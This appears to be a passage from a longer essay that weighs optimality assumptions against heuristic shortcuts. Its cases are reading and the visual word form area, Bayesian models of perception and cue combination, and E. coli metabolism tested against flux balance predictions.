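If reading reuses brain tissue that evolved for something else, that tissue should respond to other things in people who never learned to read. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. Including the late learners let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling.

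The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In the main visual test, participants watched for a star while viewing letter strings, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, so people who could not read could do the same task as everyone else.

The visual word form area responded more strongly to letter strings in people who read better. At the most word-responsive point in each person's area, reading performance accounted for 46.5 per cent of the variation in the response to strings. The link also held among people who had never been to school, so adults can still develop the specialisation. The response rose steeply from non-readers to late learners and then levelled off. The area also responded to other images, particularly faces and tools, as one would expect of tissue that had always analysed shapes.

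Reading changed much more than this one area. Better readers had stronger responses to every kind of image in another part of the visual cortex. Their primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, responded more to horizontal checkerboards, which match the direction of written Portuguese. A region that processes speech sounds responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in readers as in non-readers. An investigator who studied only "the reading region" would miss these effects.

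The dispute is about responses to faces. Dehaene and colleagues found that the visual word form area responded less to faces in readers than in non-readers. The difference was clear when they compared the ten non-readers with 11 schooled readers of similar social background (P = 0.003), but the trend with reading performance across all participants could have been due to chance (P = 0.09). The response was weaker only in tissue further from the points that responded most strongly to faces, which suggested that reading had kept the response from spreading. The reduction was most marked in people who had learned to read as children.

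Dehaene and colleagues called the competition modest. They raised the possibility that readers are worse at recognising faces but did not test it, and a weaker response in one patch of cortex does not show that face recognition is worse.

### Does reading displace anything?

In 2019, Alexis Hervais-Adelman, Falk Huettig and colleagues published a larger test with more than 90 adults in northern India, from people who could not read to skilled readers. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (2019), they also found that reading recycles tissue already sensitive to other kinds of image. But the areas for faces, houses and tools had neither moved nor shrunk. Letters and faces produced more similar patterns of activity in readers than in non-readers, especially in the left hemisphere. Huettig concluded that the visual word form area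 overlaps its neighbours without taking them over.

The larger sample makes this result more persuasive than the loss reported in 2010. But both studies compared readers with non-readers, who may differ in many other ways. If learning to read reduces the brain's response to faces mainly in childhood, the result could depend on how many of the readers had learned early.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same children over time. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. A response to words emerged while the existing map of visual categories changed very little. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* describes the tissue that came to respond to words as previously selective for tools, but other researchers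 interpret the same results as showing that it wasn't specialised for anything in particular.

A longer study did find a loss, but for limbs rather than faces. Neuroscience News reports that researchers followed about 30 children, aged 5 to 12 at the first scan, for one to five years. The region selective for words was twice as large in teenagers as in children aged 5 to 9, and the region for faces also grew, while the region for limbs halved. The researchers linked this shrinkage to the growth of the other two regions and took it as evidence of recycling. But children change in many ways over those years, so the timing does not prove that reading caused the loss.

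Whether these results support neuronal recycling depends on what the hypothesis requires. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* calls competition for territory its core tenet. If so, the idea that words displace faces is doubtful, though words may displace limbs instead. *The inferior temporal cortex* uses a narrower definition, in which older mechanisms support the new skill and constrain how people learn it, without entirely losing their original function. The evidence fits this version well, but almost any change in the size of neighbouring regions would fit it too. Mirror confusion is a better test because it follows from a specific property of the older mechanisms.

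### Shapes or connections

Researchers also disagree about what made this tissue suitable for reading. Dehaene and Cohen first emphasised the operations it performs, such as analysing combinations of visual features. Ghuman and colleagues put more weight on its connections. In five-year-olds who could not yet read, the tissue that would become the visual word form area was already more strongly connected to language regions in the left hemisphere than the neighbouring face tissue was.

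Unusual ways of reading help to separate the two explanations. Blind people activate the area when they read braille, and sighted people who learned an artificial script made of pictures of houses activated tissue overlapping the same area. Raised dots and pictures of houses share hardly any visual features, but both kinds of reader have to get from a symbol to a sound and a meaning, and good connections to language would help with that.

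Ghuman and colleagues suggest that these connections evolved for naming objects and for understanding speech, in which visible mouth movements correspond to sounds. They concede that researchers have hardly tested whether the visual word form area helps with lip-reading, so its original function is still a hypothesis. *Demystifying visual word form area visual and nonvisual response properties with precision* (Li, Hiersche and Saygin, 2024) found that, after words, the area responds most strongly to objects, and that it is the only high-level visual area that responds to language. Both findings are consistent with a link between seeing and naming, but reading may already have changed the tissue studied.

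### Anderson's wider claim

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson sees reading as one instance of a general principle. According to his theory of neural reuse, evolution often builds new abilities by combining existing circuits in new ways, and the circuits usually keep their earlier uses. Unlike neuronal recycling, which happens as an individual learns, this reuse happens mainly over evolutionary time. Anderson suggests that a circuit may perform one basic operation, its "working", which contributes to many abilities, its "uses". If so, naming a circuit after one of its uses would not identify its basic operation.

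Anderson's main evidence comes from 1,469 fMRI experiments that he collected from eleven domains, including vision, language, memory, emotion and reasoning. Each experiment had subtracted the activity in a control task, so that what remained should reflect the ability under study. When he divided the cortex into 66 large regions, each was active in an average of 9.09 of the eleven domains. To check whether this was only because the regions were large, he repeated the analysis with smaller ones. The 968 small regions that showed any activity were active in an average of 4.32 domains, and 92 per cent were active in at least two.

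These averages are hard to interpret as numbers of functions. The experiments provided 10,701 activations, or about 11 for each small region and 162 for each large one. With only 11 activations, a small region is unlikely to register in all eleven domains, so 4.32 may be too low. A large region may contain many separate specialised circuits, so 9.09 may be too high. A single activation was also enough to count a region as active in a domain.

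The philosopher Colin Klein raised a more basic objection in a commentary published with Anderson's article. The fMRI signal seems to follow the input a region receives more closely than its output, so a region can appear active without contributing to the task. Klein suggested testing whether one task weakens a region's response to another. Neurons respond less strongly if they have recently been active, so if the response weakens, the same neurons are probably serving both tasks.

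Defenders of specialised regions also point to patients who lose one ability after brain damage and keep others. Anderson replies that most patients have several problems, and that damage to a system without specialised parts can also produce a selective loss. His reply weakens the general argument, but the defenders have the stronger evidence on the visual word form area, because stimulating it disrupts reading but not naming. This result does not rule out other functions, since other tissue might compensate when someone names a face, and a test of naming would not reveal a contribution to lip-reading.

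### Starting from "this region is for reading"

For a literate adult, "this region is for reading" is a good starting point. It correctly predicts a strong response to words, links to language regions and difficulty with reading after damage. But it describes the result of learning. In *Word selectivity in high-level visual cortex and reading skill*, researchers found a region that responded more to words than to objects in only 10 of 20 children, and those 10 were much stronger readers than the rest.

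The area's selected function therefore depends on which selection process we mean. Practice tuned the tissue for reading in the adult, but natural selection had shaped it for something else, perhaps recognising or naming objects. An investigator who attributes the reading function to natural selection is wrong about its history, even if all their predictions about the adult's responses are correct.

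The optimality assumption is less reliable for reading. Someone designing a reading device from scratch would have no reason to make it treat b and d alike, or to put it among regions for faces and limbs. Practice can improve the tissue a great deal, but it starts from what the child inherited. An investigator can make sense of mirror confusion only by asking what the tissue did before the child saw a letter.

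## Human vision: optimal inference or a set of shortcuts

Natural selection has worked on vision for hundreds of millions of years, whereas it had no time to shape the brain for reading. If the optimality assumption holds for anything the brain does, vision is a good candidate. Yet Ramachandran was writing about vision when he raised the objection that Dennett took up.

Marr thought evolution had solved the problems of vision with great precision, calling nature "very careful and exact in evolving our visual systems" in a passage quoted in *Computational evolutionary perception* (Hoffman and Singh, 2012). He inferred that theorists must take extreme care too. Ramachandran's experiments led him to a different view. In *Neural Basis of Motion Perception*, a report on research for the US Air Force, Ramachandran (1992) concluded that the visual system seems to use several heuristics (shortcuts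 that usually work) at once on any given problem, rather than one sophisticated algorithm.

### Ramachandran's shortcuts

When one image quickly follows another, the visual system has to work out which feature of the first became which feature of the second. The vision researcher Shimon Ullman wrote a program that does this by trying possible matches until it finds the set with the shortest total distance. In *A Critique of Pure Vision*, Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski accept that the program is one way to solve the problem, but argue that only experiments can show how brains solve it.

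In one experiment, two dots at opposite corners of an invisible square alternated with two dots at the other corners. Each dot could equally well have moved horizontally or vertically. With several such squares on the screen, viewers always saw either all the dots move horizontally or all of them move vertically. If the visual system had matched the dots in each square separately, the motion in six squares would have been the same in only about one viewing in 32. In another experiment, a single dot blinked on and off beside a shaded square, and viewers saw it blink. When a tone sounded in the left ear as the dot appeared and in the right ear as it vanished, they saw the dot slide behind the square.

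These results are evidence against the view that the visual system is made of modules that each solve a small problem alone. They are weaker evidence against optimality, because a system that made the best use of its information would also take neighbouring dots and sounds into account.

Ramachandran's yellow square is harder to reconcile with the view that vision is well designed. He placed black dots on a yellow square that was exactly as bright as its grey background. When the dots moved, the stationary square seemed to move with them. When they moved continuously, like a conveyor belt, the square seemed to drift a short way and then jump back. Ramachandran proposed that the brain blindly attributes the dots' motion to the square, while another system registers that the square has not changed position. With a row of squares, the jumps disappeared and the row seemed to move continuously.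 A system that computed one consistent estimate of position and motion should not represent a square as moving without changing position.

Ramachandran still sought functional explanations. He suggested that several rough methods together cope better with noisy or camouflaged images than one method would, and he wanted to find out which regularities of the natural world each method exploits. Marr also looked for such regularities, but the two disagreed about whether someone who knew the problem could deduce the brain's solution from it.

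### What vision is for

Marr held that human vision produces a true description of the shapes, positions and surfaces of objects. Churchland and colleagues reply that vision evolved to guide action, such as feeding and fleeing, and that a complete internal model of the scene may be unnecessary. In experiments they describe, a computer tracks a reader's eyes and replaces the text outside a small moving window with junk. Readers of English need a window of only 17 or 18 characters to read normally. Even when they know the junk is there, they don't notice it and have the impression of seeing a whole page of text.

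Hoffman and Singh go further and deny that natural selection favours true perceptions at all. They start from Marr's view that a housefly has no conception of a surface and computes only a few useful quantities, such as how fast the image is expanding, which triggers landing. Marr made an exception for humans, but Hoffman and Singh see no reason for one, because selection depends on fitness, which depends on the animal as well as the world. A steak, for example, benefits a hungry tiger but not a cow. In their evolutionary simulations, perceptual systems tuned to fitness routinely outcompeted those tuned to truth.

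An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose foods contain 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of salt and bring an animal 1, 5, 5 or 1 units of benefit respectively, because too much salt is as bad as too little. The animal can distinguish only two categories. If it divides the foods into less salty (1 and 2) and saltier (3 and 4), both categories have an average benefit of 3, so its perception doesn't help it choose. If it groups 2 and 3 together as good, it can get 5 whenever a good food is available. This advantage disappears if benefit rises steadily with the amount of salt, or if the animal can distinguish all four amounts without using extra resources. Whether more accurate perception serves an animal less well therefore depends on the benefits and the resources required, which nobody has measured for human vision as a whole.

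Hoffman and Singh's argument weakens the assumption about function more than the assumption of optimality. Vision could still be optimal for fitness, but an investigator would have to know how our ancestors' visual abilities affected their survival and reproduction. That requires reconstructing the selection pressures and separating the abilities that selection favoured from their by-products. For example, people can see shapes in depth in a pair of random-dot images, though their distant ancestors never encountered such images. Even if a model performed this task perfectly, we could not conclude that the visual system evolved to perform it.

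Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, argues that Marr's order of work succeeds only with easy problems, such as hearing where a sound comes from. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress started from the small difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears and worked out how nerve pathways with different delays could compute the sound's direction. Evidence for such circuits appeared only much later. Recognising objects is a harder problem, and Pillow thinks it is difficult even to state it usefully. The algorithms Marr proposed for vision turned out to be dead ends, and programs that learned from large collections of images overtook them.

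### Combining sight and touch

The best evidence for optimality comes from tasks that researchers can specify exactly, such as judging an object's height by looking at it and feeling it at the same time.

Suppose that sight gives an estimate S_V and touch an estimate S_H (H for "haptic"). Each is correct on average, but has random errors with variances σ_V² and σ_H². Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter. A combined estimate gives sight a weight *w* and touch the rest:

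S = wS_V + (1 − w)S_H

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_H²

This is smallest where its derivative, 2wσ_V² − 2(1 − w)σ_H², equals zero, which gives

w = σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²) = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

Each sense gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. The combined variance is σ_V²σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²), which is lower than that of either sense alone.

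If the variance is 4 for sight and 16 for touch, in square millimetres, the best weights are 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch. For an object that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, the best estimate is then 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 52 = 56.8 mm, with a variance of 3.2. A plain average would have a variance of 5, which is worse than using sight alone.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people follow this rule. Four participants judged the height of a virtual ridge that was 55 mm tall on average. They saw it in a stereoscopic display and felt it between finger and thumb through devices that pushed back. The researchers could make the visual ridge harder to judge by scattering the dots that formed it.

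They first measured the smallest difference in height that participants could reliably detect with each sense alone. It was about 8.5 per cent of the ridge's height by touch, 4 per cent by sight with a clear image, and 20 per cent by sight with the noisiest image. These thresholds are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so they determine the best weights in advance. The weight for sight should be about 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

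Participants then saw and felt a ridge at the same time. Its seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm, but none of the participants noticed the conflict. They compared this ridge with another whose seen and felt heights were the same. If a ridge that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall seemed as tall as an ordinary ridge of 56.8 mm, the participant must have given sight a weight of 0.8. The weights that Ernst and Banks measured were close to the predicted ones. Noise varied at random from trial to trial, so participants' brains must have set the weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

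This result is persuasive because Ernst and Banks had nothing left to adjust once they had measured each sense alone. It also rules out some simpler shortcuts, such as trusting only the better sense, which would give sight a weight of 1 or 0, or always averaging the two, which would give it a weight of 0.5. The evidence from thresholds is less decisive. Combining the senses should make people more precise, and it did so by about the predicted amount, but with the clearest image the threshold was predicted to fall only from 4 per cent to about 3.6. The largest possible improvement, a threshold about 29 per cent lower, occurs when both senses are equally reliable.

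Four people judging one property is a narrow basis for a claim about perception in general. The conflicts were also small, never more than 11 per cent of the height, and Ernst and Banks expected that people might disregard one sense if the conflict were larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) point out that the experiments showing nearly optimal combination used visual and touch signals that coincided in space. The rule assumes that both senses are measuring the same object, so it would work badly for combining the look of one object with the feel of another.

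The brain could produce this result without calculating variances. Ernst and Banks describe separate populations of visual and touch neurons, in which each neuron responds most strongly to a particular height. Noise spreads the responses over more neurons. If the brain multiplied the two response patterns, the product would peak closer to the peak of the sharper pattern, much as the rule requires. A simple mechanism of the kind Ramachandran looked for could therefore produce a statistically optimal answer.

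### Illusions from one rule

Some visual illusions are consistent with optimal inference, even though illusions seem to be good evidence for imperfect shortcuts. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) showed that an optimal system should see several motion illusions if its measurements are noisy and most things move slowly.

Their model is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the evidence from the image with a prior, a distribution that represents how likely each velocity was before the image arrived. The prior is centred on zero, so slower speeds are more probable. For motion along one line, it works just like a second cue that always indicates a speed of zero:

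estimated speed = measured speed × σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ²)

Here σ_p² is the variance of the prior and σ² is the variance of the measurement. Suppose that a pattern moves at 10 units of speed and the prior has a variance of 16. If the pattern is bold and the measurement has a variance of 1, the estimate is about 9.4. If the pattern is faint and the measurement has a variance of 9, the estimate falls to 6.4. People do see faint patterns as slower than bold ones, which may be why drivers speed up in fog.

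The model also explains a stranger illusion. A narrow, faint rhombus that moves horizontally appears to move diagonally, but if it is bold or fat, people see it move more or less horizontally. A straight edge reveals only the motion at right angles to itself, since sliding it along its own length changes nothing visible. Each edge is therefore compatible with a line of possible velocities, and the lines from two differently tilted edges cross at the true one. Noise blurs the lines into bands. For a narrow rhombus, the bands are almost parallel, so they overlap over a long stretch that includes slower, diagonal velocities, which have a higher prior probability. For a fat rhombus, the bands cross at a wide angle, so the overlap is small and the prior has little effect. Boldness also shrinks the overlap, by making the bands thinner.

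Researchers had previously explained such results with separate rules. The visual system seemed to average the motions of the edges in some cases and to find where the lines crossed in others. Weiss and colleagues replaced this apparent bag of tricks with one equation, whose only adjustable number is the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior. They varied this number a hundredfold without changing the pattern of the results. No value would make the model predict that people see the motion of a narrow rhombus more accurately than that of a fat one, so an experiment could have shown the model to be wrong.

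The model was only partly successful. Most of the data came from experiments that others had already published, and Weiss and colleagues set the adjustable number by hand for each experiment. The model predicted the wrong relationship between contrast and apparent speed until they added a function for how people perceive contrast. They had no direct evidence that motion in the world is usually slow in the way their prior assumes, and Simoncelli (2006) still listed the unknown prior as a weakness. They suggested checking this by measuring real motion, and predicted that people who most underestimate the speed of faint patterns should make the largest errors of direction.

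Other motion illusions remain unexplained. In "Rotating Snakes", a printed pattern of coloured rings appears to turn. Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* that no single explanation is generally accepted. A preference for slow speeds does not by itself explain why a still picture seems to move.

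### Where people fall short

The successes are a selection from a much larger literature. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) reviews the failures. People trade speed against accuracy badly, choose poor thresholds for deciding whether they have seen something, have too much or too little confidence in their judgements, and sometimes give cues the wrong weights.

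Suppose an observer is looking for a faint target that is present on 80 per cent of trials, and all mistakes are equally bad. On one trial, the image is twice as likely to occur without the target as with it. Before the image appeared, the target was four times as likely to be present as absent, so the odds are still two to one in favour of its presence, and the best answer is "yes". People in such experiments tend to adjust their threshold for saying "yes" in the right direction but not far enough, so they say "no" too often when the target is common.

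A defender of optimality can say that laboratory tasks are artificial and that people approach them with expectations that work well elsewhere. This may well be true of some failures, but the defender needs evidence that people have those expectations. Without it, the defender could explain away any failure in the laboratory. Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead develop detailed models of how observers decide, including why they sometimes decide poorly, and test them across many tasks.

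### Any behaviour is optimal for something

The speed model shows how easily one can make an observer look optimal. With a measurement variance of 9, an observer who sees a speed of 10 as 6.4 is optimal if the prior has a variance of 16. Seeing it as 5 is optimal if the prior variance is 9, and seeing it as 8 is optimal if it is 36. Even seeing it as 12 is optimal if the prior is centred on a high enough speed. One can also adjust the objective. Hoffman and Singh mention a path beside a cliff, where an error in judging distance is fatal on one side and harmless on the other. A biased estimate may be best there, so a researcher who finds a bias can always look for a situation in which it would be optimal. In the extreme case, one can define an objective that rewards exactly what the observer did.

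Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that this happens in practice. They say that researchers can alter the prior, the assumed noise and the objective in so many arbitrary ways that their models are unfalsifiable, and that the models rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives. Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) had complained that Bayesian modellers seldom base their assumptions about the environment on measurements. This is essentially Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive stories, applied to mathematical models. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that researchers can also choose the tasks on which people do well, and a different model for each task.

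In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that the critics misdescribe why and how researchers use Bayesian models, and don't compare the approach with specific alternatives. They argue that an optimal solution supports a teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by what it achieves. Researchers can therefore use optimal solutions to understand why people behave as they do without believing that the mind is optimal in general. This resembles Dennett's use of optimality as a default.

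Bowers and Davis answered that the distinction disappears in practice, because researchers treat a model's success as evidence that people are near the optimum. They also doubted that some of the explanations amount to more than the claim that people perform well.

The critics are right that a good fit alone proves little, but their objection applies to some studies much more than others. Ernst and Banks measured the noise separately and assumed that people had no prior expectation about height, so they could not adjust either to fix a wrong prediction. Weiss and colleagues could adjust one number, but changing it could not reverse the pattern they predicted. The objection applies fully to a study that chooses a new prior and a new objective for each result. Griffiths and colleagues are also right to ask for comparisons with alternatives, since the experiment on sight and touch is convincing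 largely because relying on one sense and taking a simple average of the two both predict different results.

### Counting the cost of computation

People may fall short of the ideal answer because it takes too much time or energy to compute. Resource-rational analysis, which Griffiths set out with Falk Lieder and Noah Goodman in 2015, includes that time and energy in the objective. The best procedure is the one, among those a brain could run, that gives the greatest benefit after a deduction for the time and energy it uses. As Pillow notes, this breaks down the separation between Marr's levels, because a researcher can't identify the best procedure without knowing something about the algorithms and the hardware. Marr had reasoned similarly about the fly, which he thought would need much more computation to describe the world objectively.

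Suppose that an observer estimates something by averaging *n* noisy samples, each with a variance of 100. The average has a variance of 100/n. If each sample costs *c*, and *k* stands for how much accuracy matters, the total loss is

100k/n + cn

The loss is smallest at n = 10√(k/c). If *k* and *c* both equal 1, the observer should stop after 10 samples even though more would improve the estimate, so the best solution includes some error.

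If a researcher finds that someone takes only 5 samples, setting the cost *c* to 4 makes that optimal too. This fit doesn't test the theory, because some value of *c* would fit any number of samples. But with *c* fixed at 4, the theory predicts that the same person will take 10 samples when accuracy matters four times as much. If the person still takes 5, the theory is wrong, unless the researcher changes *c* again. Resource-rational analysis makes testable predictions when researchers measure the cost independently, for instance as time, or estimate it in one task and use the same value in others.

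The same standard applies to Ramachandran's yellow square. One could propose that we see the square drift and jump back because reconciling the brain's signals for motion and position would take more resources than it is worth. To avoid being ad hoc, the proposal would need an account of those resources that also predicts why a whole row of squares moves smoothly.

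## Bacterial growth measured against a calculated optimum

Researchers who study perception often observe behaviour first and then look for an objective that would make it optimal. With bacteria, researchers can calculate the optimum first, because biochemists know most of the reactions that turn food into new cells. They can then measure how close a real bacterium comes to the best growth the chemistry allows.

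### Flux balance analysis

The usual method of calculation is flux balance analysis. A flux is the rate at which a reaction runs. The researcher lists the cell's known reactions and records how many molecules of each substance every reaction makes or uses up. These numbers form a table, or matrix, *S*. If the amounts of substances inside the cell are steady, the cell must make each one as fast as it uses it. With *v* as the list of fluxes, this condition is

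Sv = 0

Each flux also has lower and upper limits, which can reflect the food supply or a reaction that runs in only one direction.

Many combinations of fluxes usually satisfy these constraints, so the researcher needs an objective to choose among them. For microbes, this objective is normally growth. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction and Analysis of the Pseudomonas putida KT2440 Metabolic Network* describes how models represent growth as one extra reaction that consumes the ingredients of a cell, such as amino acids and lipids. Because the constraints and the objective are linear, linear programming can find the highest growth rate that the constraints permit. The claim that the cell maximises growth is still a hypothesis, as *Signatures of Arithmetic Simplicity in Metabolic Network Architecture* points out.

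Consider an invented cell that can take up 10 units of nutrient an hour and has three reactions. Respiration (*r*) burns one unit of nutrient with one unit of oxygen and releases 5 units of energy. Fermentation (*f*) needs no oxygen, but releases only 1 unit of energy per unit of nutrient and leaves waste. Growth (*g*) combines one unit of nutrient with 5 units of energy. The constraints are

r + f + g ≤ 10 (nutrient)

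5r + f = 5g (energy)

A unit of growth uses 2 units of nutrient if respiration powers it, one to burn and one to build with, and 6 if fermentation does. With 10 units of nutrient an hour and plenty of oxygen, the cell should only respire, and its best growth rate is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. If it can get only 2 units of oxygen an hour, respiration supports 2 units of growth and uses 4 units of nutrient. Fermentation can turn the remaining 6 into one more unit of growth, so the optimum is 3, and the cell has to release waste to reach it.

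The optimum depends on how much nutrient the cell takes up. If the cell took up 12 units with plenty of oxygen, its best growth rate would be 6. A cell that grows at 5 on 10 units and a cell that grows at 6 on 12 units are therefore both optimal by this standard.

### *Escherichia coli* on glycerol

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, compared a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* with a model of its metabolism that they had built earlier and did not adjust to fit the new data. They gave the bacteria one carbon source at a time and measured growth and the uptake of nutrient and oxygen. On malate, the bacteria took up nutrient and oxygen in the proportion that was optimal in the model, and grew as fast as the model allowed for that uptake. Earlier work had found the same for acetate and succinate. On glucose, they were at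 the optimum or slightly to one side of it, where the model predicted they would release acetate as waste, and they did.

On glycerol, the measurements were scattered far from the optimum. Ibarra and colleagues then kept the bacteria growing on glycerol, repeatedly moving some of the culture to fresh medium before growth slowed, so that faster-growing variants took over. In 40 days, or about 700 generations, the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, which shortened the doubling time from about three hours to an hour and a quarter. The bacteria ended close to the predicted optimum. A second culture reached nearly the same endpoint by a slightly different path, and a third, started under different conditions, also reached the predicted optimum. Growth in the first two cultures did not change over another 300 generations.

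This is unusually good evidence for an optimality assumption, because the model predicted the endpoint of evolution before the bacteria reached it. The experiment also avoided the usual doubt about function. Nobody knows what selection favours in a wild bacterium, but here the researchers knew it favoured fast growth, because the transfers rewarded it.

However, the bacteria that were already "optimal" also improved. Over 500 to 1,000 generations on malate, succinate, acetate or glucose, their growth rates rose by 17 to about 20 per cent. They took up the nutrient and oxygen faster, and the calculated optimum rose too. Flux balance analysis had correctly predicted how well the bacteria would use what they took up, but had not predicted how much they could take up.

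### Optimal for which conditions?

Ibarra and colleagues suggested that their strain had presumably never had to compete when glycerol was its only carbon source. If so, a system may be near its optimum only in conditions its ancestors often met. The explanation is plausible, but no one has a record of which carbon sources those ancestors used.

Deleting a gene is a cleaner way to create an unfamiliar condition, because selection has not yet adapted the cell to growing without it. In *Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (2004), strains that had each lost one metabolic gene increased their growth rates by an average of 87 per cent during laboratory evolution. The model correctly predicted the final growth rate in 39 of 50 tests. In the other 11, selection may not have brought the population to the calculated optimum, or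 the calculation may have been wrong.

The original strain was only a few mutations away from growing well on glycerol. *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that the same few changes recurred across experiments, in the gene for an enzyme that processes glycerol and in genes that probably affect regulation throughout the cell. Single changes raised fitness by about 30 to 80 per cent. A better design was therefore already available to the bacteria, whereas a giraffe embryo may have no workable way to re-route its laryngeal nerve.

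A growth rate may stop rising before it reaches a limit. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* describes experiments in which populations on glycerol levelled off at about 0.64 per hour, but populations treated with a chemical that causes mutations reached 0.74. The untreated populations had perhaps run out of easily available improvements. The higher rate doesn't refute the model, which allows faster growth if the bacteria take up more glycerol.

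The more slowly *E. coli* grows on a given carbon source, the more it activates its genes for processing carbon, and the relationship is linear. Theorists had suggested that this rule always maximises growth. Towbin, Korem and colleagues (2017), in *Optimality and sub-optimality in a bacterial growth law*, altered the activity of these genes to test whether a different level would produce faster growth. The rule was optimal in many conditions, including when they interfered with the uptake of lactose, but not on several other carbon sources. By re-engineering the bacteria, they could make the rule optimal where it had not been, and the reverse. They concluded that the rule is a heuristic that often works and sometimes fails, much like the shortcuts that Ramachandran saw in vision.

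### More than one objective

Growth rate is also not the only thing a bacterium might maximise. When food is scarce, it may matter more to get as much growth as possible from each unit of nutrient, which is called the yield. The invented cell with 2 units of oxygen an hour cannot maximise both:

| Respiration | Fermentation | Nutrient used | Growth rate | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
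| 2 | 2.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

Wortel, Noor and colleagues note in *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield* (2018) that fast growth in real microbes often goes with wasteful metabolism of this kind.

Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, tested 11 objectives against fluxes measured in six conditions. They inferred the fluxes by feeding the bacteria a heavy form of carbon and tracing where it went. No single objective described the fluxes in every condition.

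Each row of the table is Pareto-optimal, meaning that the cell cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another. A cell with a growth rate of 2 and a yield of 0.30 would not be Pareto-optimal, because it could improve either one without reducing the other. In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012) looked for a set of objectives whose Pareto-optimal combinations matched 44 measured patterns of flux in *E. coli*. They started with 54 objectives, of which five fitted the data in some conditions. No pair of these five was adequate. The best set of three was the yield of cell material, the yield of ATP (the molecule that supplies cells with energy) and the smallest total flux, which stands for economical use of enzymes. On scales from 0 to 1, all 44 patterns lay within 0.025 of the Pareto-optimal surface. Random patterns that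 obeyed the same mass balance were much further away on average.

The random patterns are an important control because a whole surface of solutions now counts as optimal, and the team had chosen the three objectives by their fit to the same data. But being near the surface doesn't determine the individual fluxes inside the cell. At one level of near-optimality, the flux through a particular enzyme could range from 3 to 11 units. The actual value could not have been deduced from the three objectives alone, although different strains of *E. coli* clustered around the same one.

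The team suggested that the bacteria stay slightly below the surface because this makes it easier to switch between foods. They tested this using bacteria that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. The population had split into a type that grew fast on glucose but switched slowly to acetate, and a type that grew slowly on glucose but switched fast. If the suggestion was right, the fast switchers should have needed smaller changes of flux between the two foods. They did, while the slow switchers needed larger changes than their ancestor. The two types did not differ for conditions that the bacteria had not evolved in. An investigator who judged the fast switchers only by their growth on glucose would have thought them poorly designed.

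### Is selection enough to explain a trait?

The glycerol experiment had a precise prediction and replicate populations. Orzack and Sober argued that most tests of optimality in biology lack features like these. Their paper *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994) distinguishes three claims about a trait: that natural selection played some part in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is the best of the locally available alternatives. Biologists often present evidence for the weaker claims as if it supported the strongest.

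To test the strongest claim, a researcher builds a "censored" model, in which selection is the only evolutionary force. The model leaves out mutation, migration and chance but keeps constraints that apply to every individual, such as a wasp's need to fly. Its numerical predictions must match the data to within statistical error. Correctly predicting the general trend is too weak a test, and people judge it inconsistently. Orzack and Sober quote one book that described a set of wasp data as fitting its model with "incredible precision" and another author who saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

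Individuals must also match the prediction equally well. Suppose a model predicts that each wasp does best by digging a new nest 60 per cent of the time and entering another wasp's nest 40 per cent. If 60 per cent of wasps always dig and the rest always enter, the population average matches the prediction exactly, but no individual wasp does. Something other than selection would have to explain why the wasps differ.

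Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that allowed both checks. One concerned the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females either dig a nest or enter an existing one. The model matched the mix of behaviours in New Hampshire, where individuals did not differ significantly, but failed in Michigan. The other concerned the proportion of sons and daughters produced by the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Across 12 strains, the models mostly predicted the right trend but the wrong numbers, and they fitted some strains better than others. Selection was evidently important there but not sufficient to explain the proportions.

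The New Hampshire result is weaker than it looks because a female makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. A wasp inclined to dig half the time would dig 6 times on average, and one inclined to dig 70 per cent of the time would dig 8.4 times. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Orzack and Sober acknowledge that studying too few individuals makes a finding of optimality more likely.

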